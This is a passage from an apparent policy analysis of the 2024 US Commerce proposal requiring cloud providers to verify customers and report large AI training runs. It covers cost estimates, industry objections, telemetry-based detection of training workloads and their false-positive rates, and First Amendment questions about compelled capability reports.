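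Commerce could avoid most of this by setting the assumptions in the rule itself. For example, it could tell every provider to assume 16-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, and to report any rental whose estimated total exceeds the threshold. Every provider could then answer from its billing records, and nobody would need to install anything. Some answers would be wrong, and a customer that trained efficiently at 8 bits might go unreported.

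### Where existing records run out

The first gap in the records is ownership. A payment card shows who paid for an account but not who owns the company behind it, and the 2024 proposal would have required the names of its beneficial owners. The provider would have to ask the Lisbon company for its shareholders, check the answers, and repeat the check whenever the account gained a new beneficial owner. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients, and Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice for customers that want to hide their owners, though providers don't need such reports for billing.

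A customer could also divide a large training run among several accounts, each with a different name and payment card. The provider has the usage data for every account but has to work out that they belong together, perhaps from shared owners, addresses or login patterns. A provider that already looks for such links to catch fraud could reuse that work. Other providers would have to build a matching system and investigate false matches.

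When a customer buys through a reseller, the provider may have no record of that customer. The provider knows how many chips the reseller's account used, but the reseller has the end customer's name, if anyone does. The 2024 proposal addressed this by making providers supervise their foreign resellers. A provider would have to hand over a reseller's identification programme within ten days of a request from Commerce, and end the relationship within 30 days if it had evidence that the reseller was not following the programme. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, counted the reseller duties among a "raft of obligations". These duties involve contracts and policing, which require more than copying figures from a billing system.

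Keeping records for longer adds little to storage costs, but it means the provider holds more customer data. The proposal would have required providers to keep records for two years after an account closed, so a provider would have held documents from the first day of a five-year account for seven years. The Consumer Choice Center (2024), an advocacy group, objected that providers would become liable for a store of names, card numbers, cryptocurrency details and IP addresses, which raised the risk of privacy breaches. The objection is weaker for data that a provider already keeps, but if a provider normally deletes login records after a few months, keeping them for years would mean that a breach could expose more data.

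A provider can't tell from its own billing records how much computation a training run used in total if the developer split the run among several providers. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15,000 H100s for 90 days at each of three providers in turn. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, each provider would calculate about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The whole run would use about 1.4 × 10^26, which is above it.

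Heim and colleagues propose that providers also track the rate of computation, because a customer using 15,000 chips at once is computing at the rate of a very large training run even if it leaves early. Providers could also compare records with one another, but sharing customer information with competitors may raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim therefore ask the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

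Commerce could instead add up the figures itself. Each provider would file only its own records, so the work would remain routine, but the filing threshold would have to be well below 10^26 to capture the partial runs. Commerce would then receive reports on many customers who were doing nothing of interest, so lightening the duty on providers would reduce their customers' privacy.

### What Commerce expected the rule to cost

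The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposal would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is about $11,000 for each of 25 providers, and the high one is about $93,000 for each of 1,837 companies. The breakdown below spreads one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate, so its low total is slightly higher than $270,672.

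| Annual cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing an identification programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Collecting and checking customers' details | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
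| Processing reseller and AI training reports | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

Commerce calculated these costs from the working hours of operations managers, at $118 an hour, and lawyers, at $157. It included nothing for engineers, software or equipment, although it expected providers to maintain a secure record-keeping system. In effect, it treated the whole rule as routine disclosure plus some office work. That is reasonable for the Lisbon company's chip count and payment details, but the estimate omits the cost of measuring utilisation, linking accounts or building the detection tools covered by the annual certification form.

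The estimate for identity checks also depends on how many accounts each company is assumed to open. Commerce allowed about 20 minutes, or $39, for each new account, and assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 accounts covered by the rule each year. That range may suit a small reseller, but the largest providers sell to customers worldwide. If one of them opened a million covered accounts in a year, the checks alone would cost it about $39 million at Commerce's rate. Automation would reduce the cost per account, but the provider would have to pay for the automation.

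The high estimate, by contrast, is too high because it includes every US telecommunications reseller, although Commerce admitted that most of them probably don't resell cloud computing. The true total could be near the middle of the range, but mostly by coincidence.

Commerce expected providers to spend an average of 20 minutes on each AI training report. A clerk might manage that if the report contained only identity details, chip type, dates and an estimate of operations. But to answer the draft's questions about the customer's own security, the provider would have to write to the customer, wait for answers and perhaps have a lawyer read them before certifying that the report was "true, correct, and complete". Commerce gave no separate total for training reports and did not estimate how many there would be.

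The Paperwork Reduction Act estimate is in hours instead of dollars:

- 245,229 hours for companies to learn about the rule and to develop and start running their identification programmes
- 84,494 hours to update and certify the programmes
- 127,328 hours to educate foreign resellers and process reports

These figures are based on 692 to 929 companies, depending on the task. Those numbers are roughly halfway between the low and high counts, so they also include hundreds of telecommunications resellers that the rule might not cover.

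Commerce's estimate of the government's own costs appears to contain a mistake. It expected two officials to spend ten hours each per notification on 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, and gave the total as $409,200. Those numbers multiply to $1,023,000. The printed total would be correct if each official spent four hours per notification.

Commerce did not put a dollar value on the benefits because it lacked data on how many attacks use American cloud services and how much they cost. It argued that the losses were "undoubtedly high", but OMB would have had to judge the paperwork burden without a dollar figure for the benefits.

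### What the industry said

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the 2024 proposal, according to Sara Friedman of Inside Cybersecurity. Amazon Web Services raised security concerns. BSA, a trade association for large software companies, asked Commerce to narrow the rule and reduce its cost to providers. Microsoft argued for more targeted know-your-customer requirements. It did not object to the basic idea, since its president, Brad Smith, had called for similar checks on customers who develop powerful AI.

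Other commenters doubted that the identity checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the programme depends on hackers telling the truth about who and where they are, and that it would take effort away from better defences. It cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first computer they broke into, and that the fastest took two minutes. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

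Industry groups also raised concerns about competition and privacy. In its response to the earlier notice, BSA (2021) warned that the costs would make American providers less competitive and that other governments would use the American rule to justify similar demands. The i2Coalition (2024) had "grave concerns" about the effect on internet companies and on users around the world who value the privacy of their personal and commercial data.

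These groups represent companies that would have had to pay to comply with the rule, or are sympathetic to them, so their predictions about cost deserve some caution. The argument about evasion is stronger, because Commerce itself acknowledged in 2021 that foreign hackers can often obtain fake names and identity documents. Evasion also matters legally, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to consider whether the information it collects will have practical use, and a false name has very little.

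The same argument is much weaker against reports of large training runs. A hacker needs only a small server for a few hours and can discard it afterwards, whereas a developer aiming for 10^26 operations needs tens of thousands of chips for months. A false name would not hide the size of that rental from the provider. Heim and colleagues similarly propose identity checks only on the few customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and they decline to defend checks on every foreign customer.

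Commerce's cost estimate also suggests that a narrower rule would be much cheaper. In the high estimate, identity checks and programme updates make up 84 percent of the total, while processing resellers' reports and reports on AI training makes up about 9 percent. A duty that covered only the largest rentals would avoid most of the 84 percent. Each provider would also have so few customers to question about ownership and security that its staff could do it by telephone.

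## Working out what a customer is running

A provider that had to report only training runs would need to classify its customers' workloads, even if the duty covered only the largest rentals. Companies also rent thousands of chips to run finished models for the public, and a bill doesn't show which kind of work the chips did.

This complicates Lu's distinction between reporting large training runs and building new ways to "scrutinize user training activity". A provider has to work out that a training run took place before it can report it, so the burden of reporting depends on how much scrutiny that takes.

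### Signs of training

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips run data through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (the backward pass), and then change the weights (the optimiser update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, so Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

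The optimiser update is the easiest part of training to recognise. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a chip's power use dips briefly during the update, probably because the chip is mostly moving data to and from memory.

Large training runs are also visible in network traffic, because thousands of chips working on one model constantly exchange results, producing heavy, regular traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues expect these runs to keep their chips steadily busy and to send little data to or from the internet. An inference service, by contrast, receives questions and sends answers all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

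Other heavy computing is harder to rule out. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. The Lisbon drug company might well be simulating molecules on its 1,000 chips. To tell the difference, the provider would need another signal, such as the share of the chips' instructions that are multiply-and-add operations, which are typical of AI.

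Some jobs alternate between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers (inference) and then learns from the ones that score well (training).

### From hardware list to follow-up

Heim and colleagues describe how to turn these signs into a decision. The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train one of the most advanced models at a reasonable cost and speed. The list should be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of chip, and it rules out the vast majority of customers.

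For each configuration, the provider then gathers labelled examples, which are readings from jobs whose type it already knows. It uses them to set thresholds by hand or to train a classifier, a program that sorts new jobs by their resemblance to the examples. Collecting examples at full scale would be expensive, because one day on 10,000 chips uses 240,000 chip-hours that the provider could have sold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their data and simulate some of the jobs.

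Once the system is running, the provider checks the identity of anyone who wants a listed configuration and asks what they intend to run. Software compares this declaration with the readings, and staff follow up doubtful cases.

If the Lisbon company declares that it is training a model, the provider doesn't have to infer it. The provider has a record it can pass on, much as the lawyer in *Sindel* could pass on what his clients had told him. The provider needs the classifier mainly for customers who say they are doing something else.

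*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a simpler method that needs no labelled examples. If a customer declares training, the provider applies the label "training". Otherwise, it checks whether the job exceeds thresholds for total computation, speed, and the capacity of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three is "training", one that exceeds only some is "potentially training", and one that exceeds none is "non-training". Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to cause them.

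That expectation looks optimistic. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations. The Lisbon company's chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 in a month, so the company would count as "potentially training" whatever it ran. It might also exceed the speed threshold, which they would set low enough that a frontier model would take at least three to four years to train below it. Spreading 10^26 operations over four years gives about 8 × 10^17 a second, and the Lisbon chips can reach 10^18. If the machines had fast links between them, a month of molecular simulation would be labelled "training". The method is cheap and uses data that providers mostly have, but it only identifies customers who could be training a model.

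### What the experiments found

Heim and colleagues relied on earlier experiments with the MIT Supercloud data. They had doubts about applying the results to a commercial cloud, because researchers had run most of the labelled jobs themselves, with unusually uniform software and few hardware set-ups.

Work from 2026 used newer chips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips output every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables to measure the current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

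| Experiment | Data | Categories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Supercloud classifiers | More than 3,000 jobs | AI jobs from ten model architectures | 95% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 training, 352 inference, 185 other | Training or not | 98.2% accuracy; missed 1.1% of training and mislabelled 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads | Training, inference or non-AI | 97% accuracy |
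| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one chip running one small model | Declared work or not | Flagged at least 99.9% of undeclared training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. These experiments begin to measure this, but only on a small scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time and about 117 chip-hours in all, while the Lisbon rental alone comes to 720,000 chip-hours.

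A classifier can also fail on ordinary work that was missing from the examples it learned from. Kimpson applied a published version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to recordings of a model processing prompts, which is a normal part of inference. The classifier labelled every recording as training. Differences in the measuring equipment may explain some of this, but both teams used the same type of chip, and a commercial cloud would vary far more.

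Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. It compares the current with recordings of the declared work and raises an alarm when they differ. But an alarm indicates only that the work is undeclared, not that it is training. When the chip did undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The recordings also have to be thorough. When they came from a few minutes of a single session, 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days looked undeclared.

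### How many reports would be false

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 62 percent of the runs were training. When their classifier labelled a run as training, it was right 97 percent of the time. Large training runs are rare in a commercial cloud, so the same classifier's training labels would be right much less often there.

Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 rentals in a year, of which 100 are training runs, and the experiment's error rates hold for whole rentals. The classifier would flag 99 of the 100 training runs. It would also flag 3.06 percent of the other 9,900 rentals, or about 303. If the provider reported every flagged rental, about three out of four reports would be false.

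| Rentals classified | Training runs among them | Training runs found | False reports at a 3.06% error rate | False reports at a 5% error rate | Share of reports that are false (3.06%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 303 | 495 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 28 | 45 | 22% |
| 200 | 100 | 99 | 3 | 5 | 3% |

The lower rows assume that the provider first discards rentals too small to matter, which the hardware list in Heim and colleagues' process helps it do. Without the list, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall from about 3 percent to 0.03 percent to produce equally few false reports. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when the reports go to a regulator.

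The 2024 proposal defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that a covered transaction existed, so the calculation also affects whether a flag gives the provider knowledge. If only one flag in four is correct, a flag alone hardly shows a high probability. But 97 percent of flags are correct if the provider has already narrowed the list to 200 large rentals, and it would then have trouble denying that it knew.

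Rahman and Tajdari measured their error rates on 30-second windows, so the rates for whole rentals could be higher or lower. At their error rate, about 2,600 of the 86,400 windows from one chip running inference for 30 days would look like training. If the errors were scattered at random, the provider could avoid nearly all false reports by waiting until most of a day's windows were flagged. The classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised runs when it had examples from the same type of chip, which gives this approach some support. But accuracy fell to 97.6 percent on average when Rahman and Tajdari left a whole kind of workload out of the examples. Kimpson's result with prompt reading suggests that errors can cluster, so a customer whose normal work resembles training might be flagged every day.

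Kimpson reported a single false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate monitors on each of the Lisbon company's 1,000 chips would give the provider about 80,000 false alarms in the month. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, though, and a working system would combine readings from many chips. Nobody has yet tested such a system on a commercial cluster.

A provider can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier will then miss more training runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a sensitive setting and providers to prefer one that flags fewer legitimate customers. If a rule required classification without specifying acceptable error rates, the provider would choose them, or they would be settled in a later dispute over whether its tools were good enough.

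### Divided jobs, disguises and missing signals

Correct classification doesn't help detect a training run split among providers if each part is too small to report. Seferis and Fist propose that providers send details of smaller jobs to a central body, with a code in place of each customer's name. That body would combine a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. It would then mark the customer for inspection if the jobs' total computation or combined speed crossed a threshold.

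In their proposal, Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that governments in different countries cooperate, and that identity checks connect each customer's accounts. A customer could hide that connection by using a shell company. They also count the method as a success if an evader would need three years or more to train a model, because the model would be out of date by then. They acknowledge that the method would fail if developers could train a frontier model in separate parts that hardly communicate. The experiments they cite reduced communication about 500-fold, but only for small models on 32 chips.

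Customers may also disguise training as other work. Ansari considers classification ready for use with cooperative customers but not yet against those trying to evade it. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises and then retrained a classifier on them. It then detected every disguise it had been trained on, but only 43 to 87 percent of the training hidden by new disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked.

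The classifier did better on disguised training that ran on several chips, which is the case that matters most. It detected at least 99.6 percent of that training, even when the disguise was absent from the classifier's own training data. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and a customer who rents more chips to make up for the delay becomes more conspicuous.

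Sometimes the provider doesn't receive the signals, or can't trust them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes how virtualisation, which lets several customers share a chip, hides detailed readings and makes it hard to attribute usage. This matters little for frontier training, which uses whole machines. But a customer who rents whole machines may also control the software that reports the readings, and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't have that control. Confidential computing, which prevents the provider from reading the customer's memory, may also withhold some of the chip's readings. In these cases the provider would have to rely on billing records and outside measurements.

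### Analysing records or inspecting customers

There is a good case that a classifier only analyses records. Providers told Heim and colleagues that they often use these readings to understand customers' workloads so they can run their services more efficiently. The nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment include no code, training data or model weights. Drawing a new conclusion from old records isn't enough to make something an inspection, since a shop does the same when it works out who its ten biggest customers are.

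The opposing argument is that inferring what a customer is running gives the provider new information. The Lisbon company may have told nobody that it was training a model, and a provider that works this out from temperature and power readings has learned something about the company's work. Egan and Heim argue that oversight based on usage records requires no privacy trade-off because the provider already has them. That is persuasive for chip-hours but less so for what software can deduce from thousands of readings a day. Heim and colleagues also caution that analysing some of this metadata could expose details of a customer's data. Mistakes matter more, too, when the purpose is reporting. A mistaken report puts an innocent customer's name in a government file, whereas a provider that misjudges a job while trying to run its data centre efficiently wastes some electricity.

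Each side is right about some versions of the duty. Which side is right depends partly on whether the provider has to collect new data, whether it already runs the analysis for its own purposes, and whether a person has to review the result.

| What the provider must do | New data? | Already done for its own purposes? | Human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rentals above a set number of chips and hours | No | Mostly, through billing | No |
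| Run a classifier on readings it already keeps | No | Something similar, at some providers | Yes, to avoid many false reports |
| Start recording chip readings for a classifier | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attach power probes to customers' chips | Yes | No | Yes |

The probe is an inspection mechanism. Gargiulo and Kulp say using one would require its own regulation, physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Requiring a provider to start recording chip readings would be less intrusive, but the provider would still have to build a system to learn about its customers for the government's benefit.

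A classifier that runs on existing readings is the hardest version to place. Under the paperwork rules, the work of building it counts as a burden unless Commerce can show that such analysis is usual and customary. The six interviews that Heim and colleagues conducted would be weak evidence of that, particularly since a provider can improve efficiency without deciding whether a job is legally a training run. The classifier also raises a First Amendment problem, because in the unfiltered example above, the statement "this customer trained a model" would fail the Ninth Circuit's test of literal truth in three out of four reports.

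Human review would make the reports more accurate, but it would also make the duty more burdensome. If an engineer needed a day to investigate each of the 402 flags, the reviews would take 402 working days a year, about 300 of those days on customers who weren't training anything. The engineer would also have to question customers and study their jobs. That is close to the scrutiny that worries Lu, and it raises the question of whether the provider is searching on the government's behalf. Without the review, though, the provider would send the government hundreds of false reports.

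Commerce could avoid much of this by asking providers for measurements instead of a judgment about what the customer was running. A provider that already records such facts can truthfully report that a customer used 12,000 chips for 100 days, kept them steadily busy and exchanged little data with the internet. It could attach any declaration from the customer. Officials would then decide which rentals looked like training and follow up themselves, at the government's expense. However, they would also receive more information about customers who weren't training models, such as those simulating molecules.

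## Reporting what a model is for or what it can do

The 2024 proposal covered only models that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, so even a provider that knew a customer was training a model would need to know more to apply it. The more a provider has to report about a model, the harder the evidence is to get.

| Statement about the Lisbon company | Evidence needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
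| It used at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations | Chip count, hours and the chip's peak speed | The provider |
| It trained a model | The customer's declaration, or chip readings and a classifier | The customer; some providers could infer it |
| Its model could aid cyberattacks | The model itself, test tasks and experts to interpret the results | The customer, if anyone |

A statement of what the model is for is easier to obtain. The provider can ask the customer and report the answer, such as "drug discovery", as what the customer said. But the proposal depended on what people could do with a model, whatever its purpose. If a software company trains a model to find flaws in its own programs and fix them, the proposal could still cover it, because an attacker could use the same model to find flaws to exploit. Lu expects that providers might have to judge a model's purpose. Judging what other people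 could do with it, as the proposed text would require, is harder.

### The trigger in the 2024 proposal

Under the proposal's definition, as reproduced by AGORA, a covered model must have either the "technical conditions" of a dual-use foundation model or "technical parameters of concern". It must also have capabilities that could aid or automate some part of a malicious cyber operation. The listed examples include finding software vulnerabilities, selecting targets, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and generating misinformation.

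A provider could not check even the technical half against its records. A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many different settings. None of this appears on a bill. The technical half also covers capability, because the model must perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Commerce never defined "technical parameters of concern", a phrase that BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, called imprecise.

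The Department of Commerce did offer a way around these difficulties, which was to count a model as covered if it met technical conditions published in the Federal Register. Commerce described these determinations as binding and gave one example of a possible condition, a threshold for the computation used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce would set conditions for judging a model's capabilities, and the provider would apply them to its customers. Lu is therefore only partly right in writing that the draft did not indicate who would determine these capabilities or how. The proposal itself contained no conditions, however, and it did not exempt models that failed to meet them. Without conditions, a provider would have to report when it was aware of a high probability that a rental "could result" in a model with "potential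 capabilities" that "could be used" in an attack. Read literally, this covers almost any large language model, since nearly all of them can help write a convincing fraudulent email.

### What "knowledge" of a capability would require

The companies in the proposal's four worked examples are unusually well informed. In one, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model whose specifications the provider can read. In another, a US company invests in a foreign developer, partly with computing credits, and has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train a covered model. In the other two, a US company trains the model itself for a foreign client. Commerce gave no example of a customer who rents chips through a website without saying what they are for.

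One of these examples also undermines the distinction between technical conditions and capabilities. In it, new insights into a model's capabilities give the company reason to believe the model will meet the technical conditions. Technical conditions are useful mainly because they spare a company from judging capability, but in this example Commerce expected the company to judge capability in order to apply them.

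Commerce took its definition of knowledge from export-control law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to look first for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be going to an inappropriate user or use. BIS enforces this standard, and NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on both what an exporter actually knew and what it had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability.

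For training reports, Commerce asked the public to suggest red flags that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. Renting 20,000 chips would be a clear red flag, but an interest in security research would be much vaguer and would apply to many legitimate companies.

A provider could learn of a capability from a customer's published test results, a press release or a conversation with its engineers. If the provider consciously disregarded such facts, officials could infer that it knew of the capability. They could not draw that inference about a provider that had no such facts. However, Commerce wrote that failing to report would be a violation when a provider "knows or should know" of the transaction. "Should know" could cover a provider that was merely careless, though Commerce expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties more often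 than criminal ones.

A cautious provider might therefore report every large rental. But it would have to certify that each report was true and correct any error within 15 days of learning about it. It isn't obvious when a provider would learn that it had misjudged a model's capability.

### What a capability evaluation needs

An evaluator has to use a model to find out whether it could help with cyberattacks. The evaluator needs the model's weights, or at least a connection for sending it instructions. The evaluator also needs test tasks, such as finding a planted flaw in a program or breaking into a practice network sealed off from the internet. A model that fails at first may succeed with better instructions or software tools, so the evaluator has to try different ones.

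Experts then have to decide what the results mean. A model might solve 30 of 40 tasks but give little help to an attacker who already has standard hacking tools, so competent experts who agree on the score could still disagree about whether the model would "aid" an attack.

The reporting deadline is a further obstacle. If a provider had 15 days to report a 90-day training run that was clearly covered from the start, the report would be due long before anyone could test the finished model, so the provider would have to predict what the model could do.

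The provider also wouldn't normally have access to the model once training ended. BSA told Commerce that many providers deliberately limit their access to customers' data, and that contracts often forbid them to look at it except in narrow circumstances. BSA had an interest in stressing these limits because its members would have had to comply with the rule. But Heim and colleagues, who want providers to do more, found much the same limits.

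Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop their own AI models, so they have test tasks and experts, but a customer that competes with them would have good reason not to let them examine an unfinished model. Most smaller providers would have to hire experts. Of the 1,812 telecommunications resellers in Commerce's upper estimate of affected companies, 1,791 had 500 or fewer employees.

### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

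Measuring training compute is the obvious substitute for testing a model. BSA recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations because models trained with more compute tend to perform better. It conceded that the threshold would include some harmless uses and miss powerful smaller models. Lu likewise notes that one cannot tell a model's purpose or its capability for malicious use from the amount of compute.

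Part of the trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta had reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered Meta's model but not DeepSeek's, even though V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

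Fine-tuning weakens the link further. A customer can download a finished model and train it a little more on specialised examples. The provider's records show only this last step, not the much larger computation someone else used to train the original model. A regulator could count the original training too, but the provider doesn't know which model the customer started from.

Distillation trains a model on examples from a more capable one. In January 2025, DeepSeek described fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, then solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a US mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 percent.

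DeepSeek's distillation probably took very little computation. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. The Lisbon company's 1,000 chips could do that in about an hour at 40 percent utilisation. This example involves mathematics rather than hacking, but a developer could try the same method with any skill a larger model can demonstrate.

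### Compelled opinions and disputed facts

Lu argues that a provider's judgment about malicious uses may not be "purely factual", in which case the lenient Zauderer test would not apply. Three Ninth Circuit rulings are relevant, though none involved cloud computing.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered California's requirement that social media companies report whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech and misinformation. California pointed out that companies only had to describe their existing policies. The court thought this made little difference, because a company's opinion on what counts as hate speech does not become commercial speech just because the company writes it into a policy. It contrasted these reports with Texas's requirement that platforms disclose "high-level statistics" that did not single out controversial topics.

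The reports at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) were closer to capability reports because they involved predictions of harm. California required online businesses to assess whether new services could expose children to harmful content. The state argued that a business could estimate this risk without giving an opinion on which content was harmful. It gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material on the subject. The court disagreed because a business can't call that a risk until it has decided whether the material is harmful. The Ninth Circuit noted in a later appeal that the reporting requirement remains blocked.

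These two rulings help a provider most against the proposal's reference to misinformation, which was also one of the categories in *X Corp.* To report that a model could assist with misinformation, a provider would need some view of what counts as misinformation. The reference also fit poorly with the proposal's own definition of malicious cyber activity, which covered attempts to compromise computer systems or the information on them. Commerce could remove much of the constitutional risk by deleting the reference.

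The rulings are much less useful for challenging a duty to report that a model can find software vulnerabilities, because whether a model can do this is a technical question, not a political one. The *NetChoice* court also objected that California had made businesses act as censors, but Commerce would not have required providers to suppress anything. The court added that a duty to measure other kinds of risk and report them to the government "might not create a problem".

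A provider could instead argue that the facts are in dispute. In the Ninth Circuit's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), farm groups challenged California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. The main holding, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*, was that a warning about a risk that no regulator had confirmed, or that only a small subset of scientists recognised, did not directly advance the state's interest in health. According to Lu, the court also considered it controversial to call something carcinogenic without a strong scientific consensus.

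There can hardly be a consensus about an unfinished model that only its developer has seen. The comparison with the glyphosate case is imperfect, though. California required companies to make a prescribed statement to the public, while a provider would send Commerce its own conclusion. Scientists had also studied glyphosate and disagreed about it, while a provider would usually have no studies of a customer's model.

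This lack of evidence may be the provider's best argument. The Fifth Circuit requires facts to support a statement. An evaluator who had tested a model and found 30 flaws with its help could probably meet that requirement, but a provider that had seen only chip-hours could not, even if its guess turned out to be correct. The Ninth Circuit tests for literal truth, but "this model could aid a cyberattack" is literally true of so many models that officials would learn almost nothing from it.

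The climate case, *Sanchez*, has a similar contrast between measurements and assessments. Before the appeal, the district court treated emissions figures as factual disclosures under Zauderer but applied intermediate scrutiny to reports on climate-related financial risk, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit’s January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*. A compute total resembles a company's own emissions figure, and a capability assessment resembles the risk report.

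A provider wouldn't automatically win by showing that a capability report is an opinion. The *Stolfi* majority preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for political or ideological statements, and a prediction about software flaws is neither. But showing this would make the rule harder for Commerce to defend.

### Replacing the judgment with a number

Commerce could avoid most of this by defining the trigger entirely in terms of facts that providers have, which would leave any judgment about danger to the government. Executive Order 14110 had already done so. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a model would count as potentially useful for cyberattacks if training it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a combined peak of 10^20 operations a second. A provider knows its own machines and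 links, and can estimate the operations from the customer's bill.

Even this definition had a gap. About 38,000 H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision. Their combined peak is only about 3.8 × 10^19 operations a second, so a model trained on them would fall outside the definition despite reaching the compute threshold.

A provider might also object to the wording of the form. It might accept a duty to report a "large training run" but object to filing the same figures under the heading "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit objected to making companies describe their practices in words the state prescribed. Commerce could avoid the objection by using the heading "large training run".

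Commerce would also need to choose its procedure carefully. It planned to publish the conditions as interpretive rules, which agencies can normally issue without public comment because they only explain existing law. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), the Seventh Circuit rejected an interpretive rule that required eight-foot fences around dangerous animals. The underlying regulation required only sound construction, and the court thought the agency should have sought comments before choosing a number. A provider could make the same argument about the 10^26 figure, although Commerce might rely on an exception for foreign affairs. Relatedly, BSA complained that frequent revisions would leave providers without predictable benchmarks.

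The larger cost is that a number catches the wrong models. The weather model and the hacking model below are hypothetical.

| Training job | Operations | Reported at 10^26? | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large weather model | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | None |
| DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | Some |
| Downloaded model fine-tuned on hacking examples | 1.5 × 10^21 | No | Possibly a great deal |

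Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. To catch the hacking model, Commerce would have to lower it to about 10^21 operations, which the Lisbon company's chips could perform in 17 minutes at full speed. Adding a condition about the training data would separate the weather model from the others, but the provider can't see the data.

Commerce could still use a high threshold to decide which developers to question, since a developer can test its own model and report the results. Officials could rule out the weather model after one phone call, but they would never hear about the hacking model because it falls below the threshold.

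## Reporting what is known and being made to search

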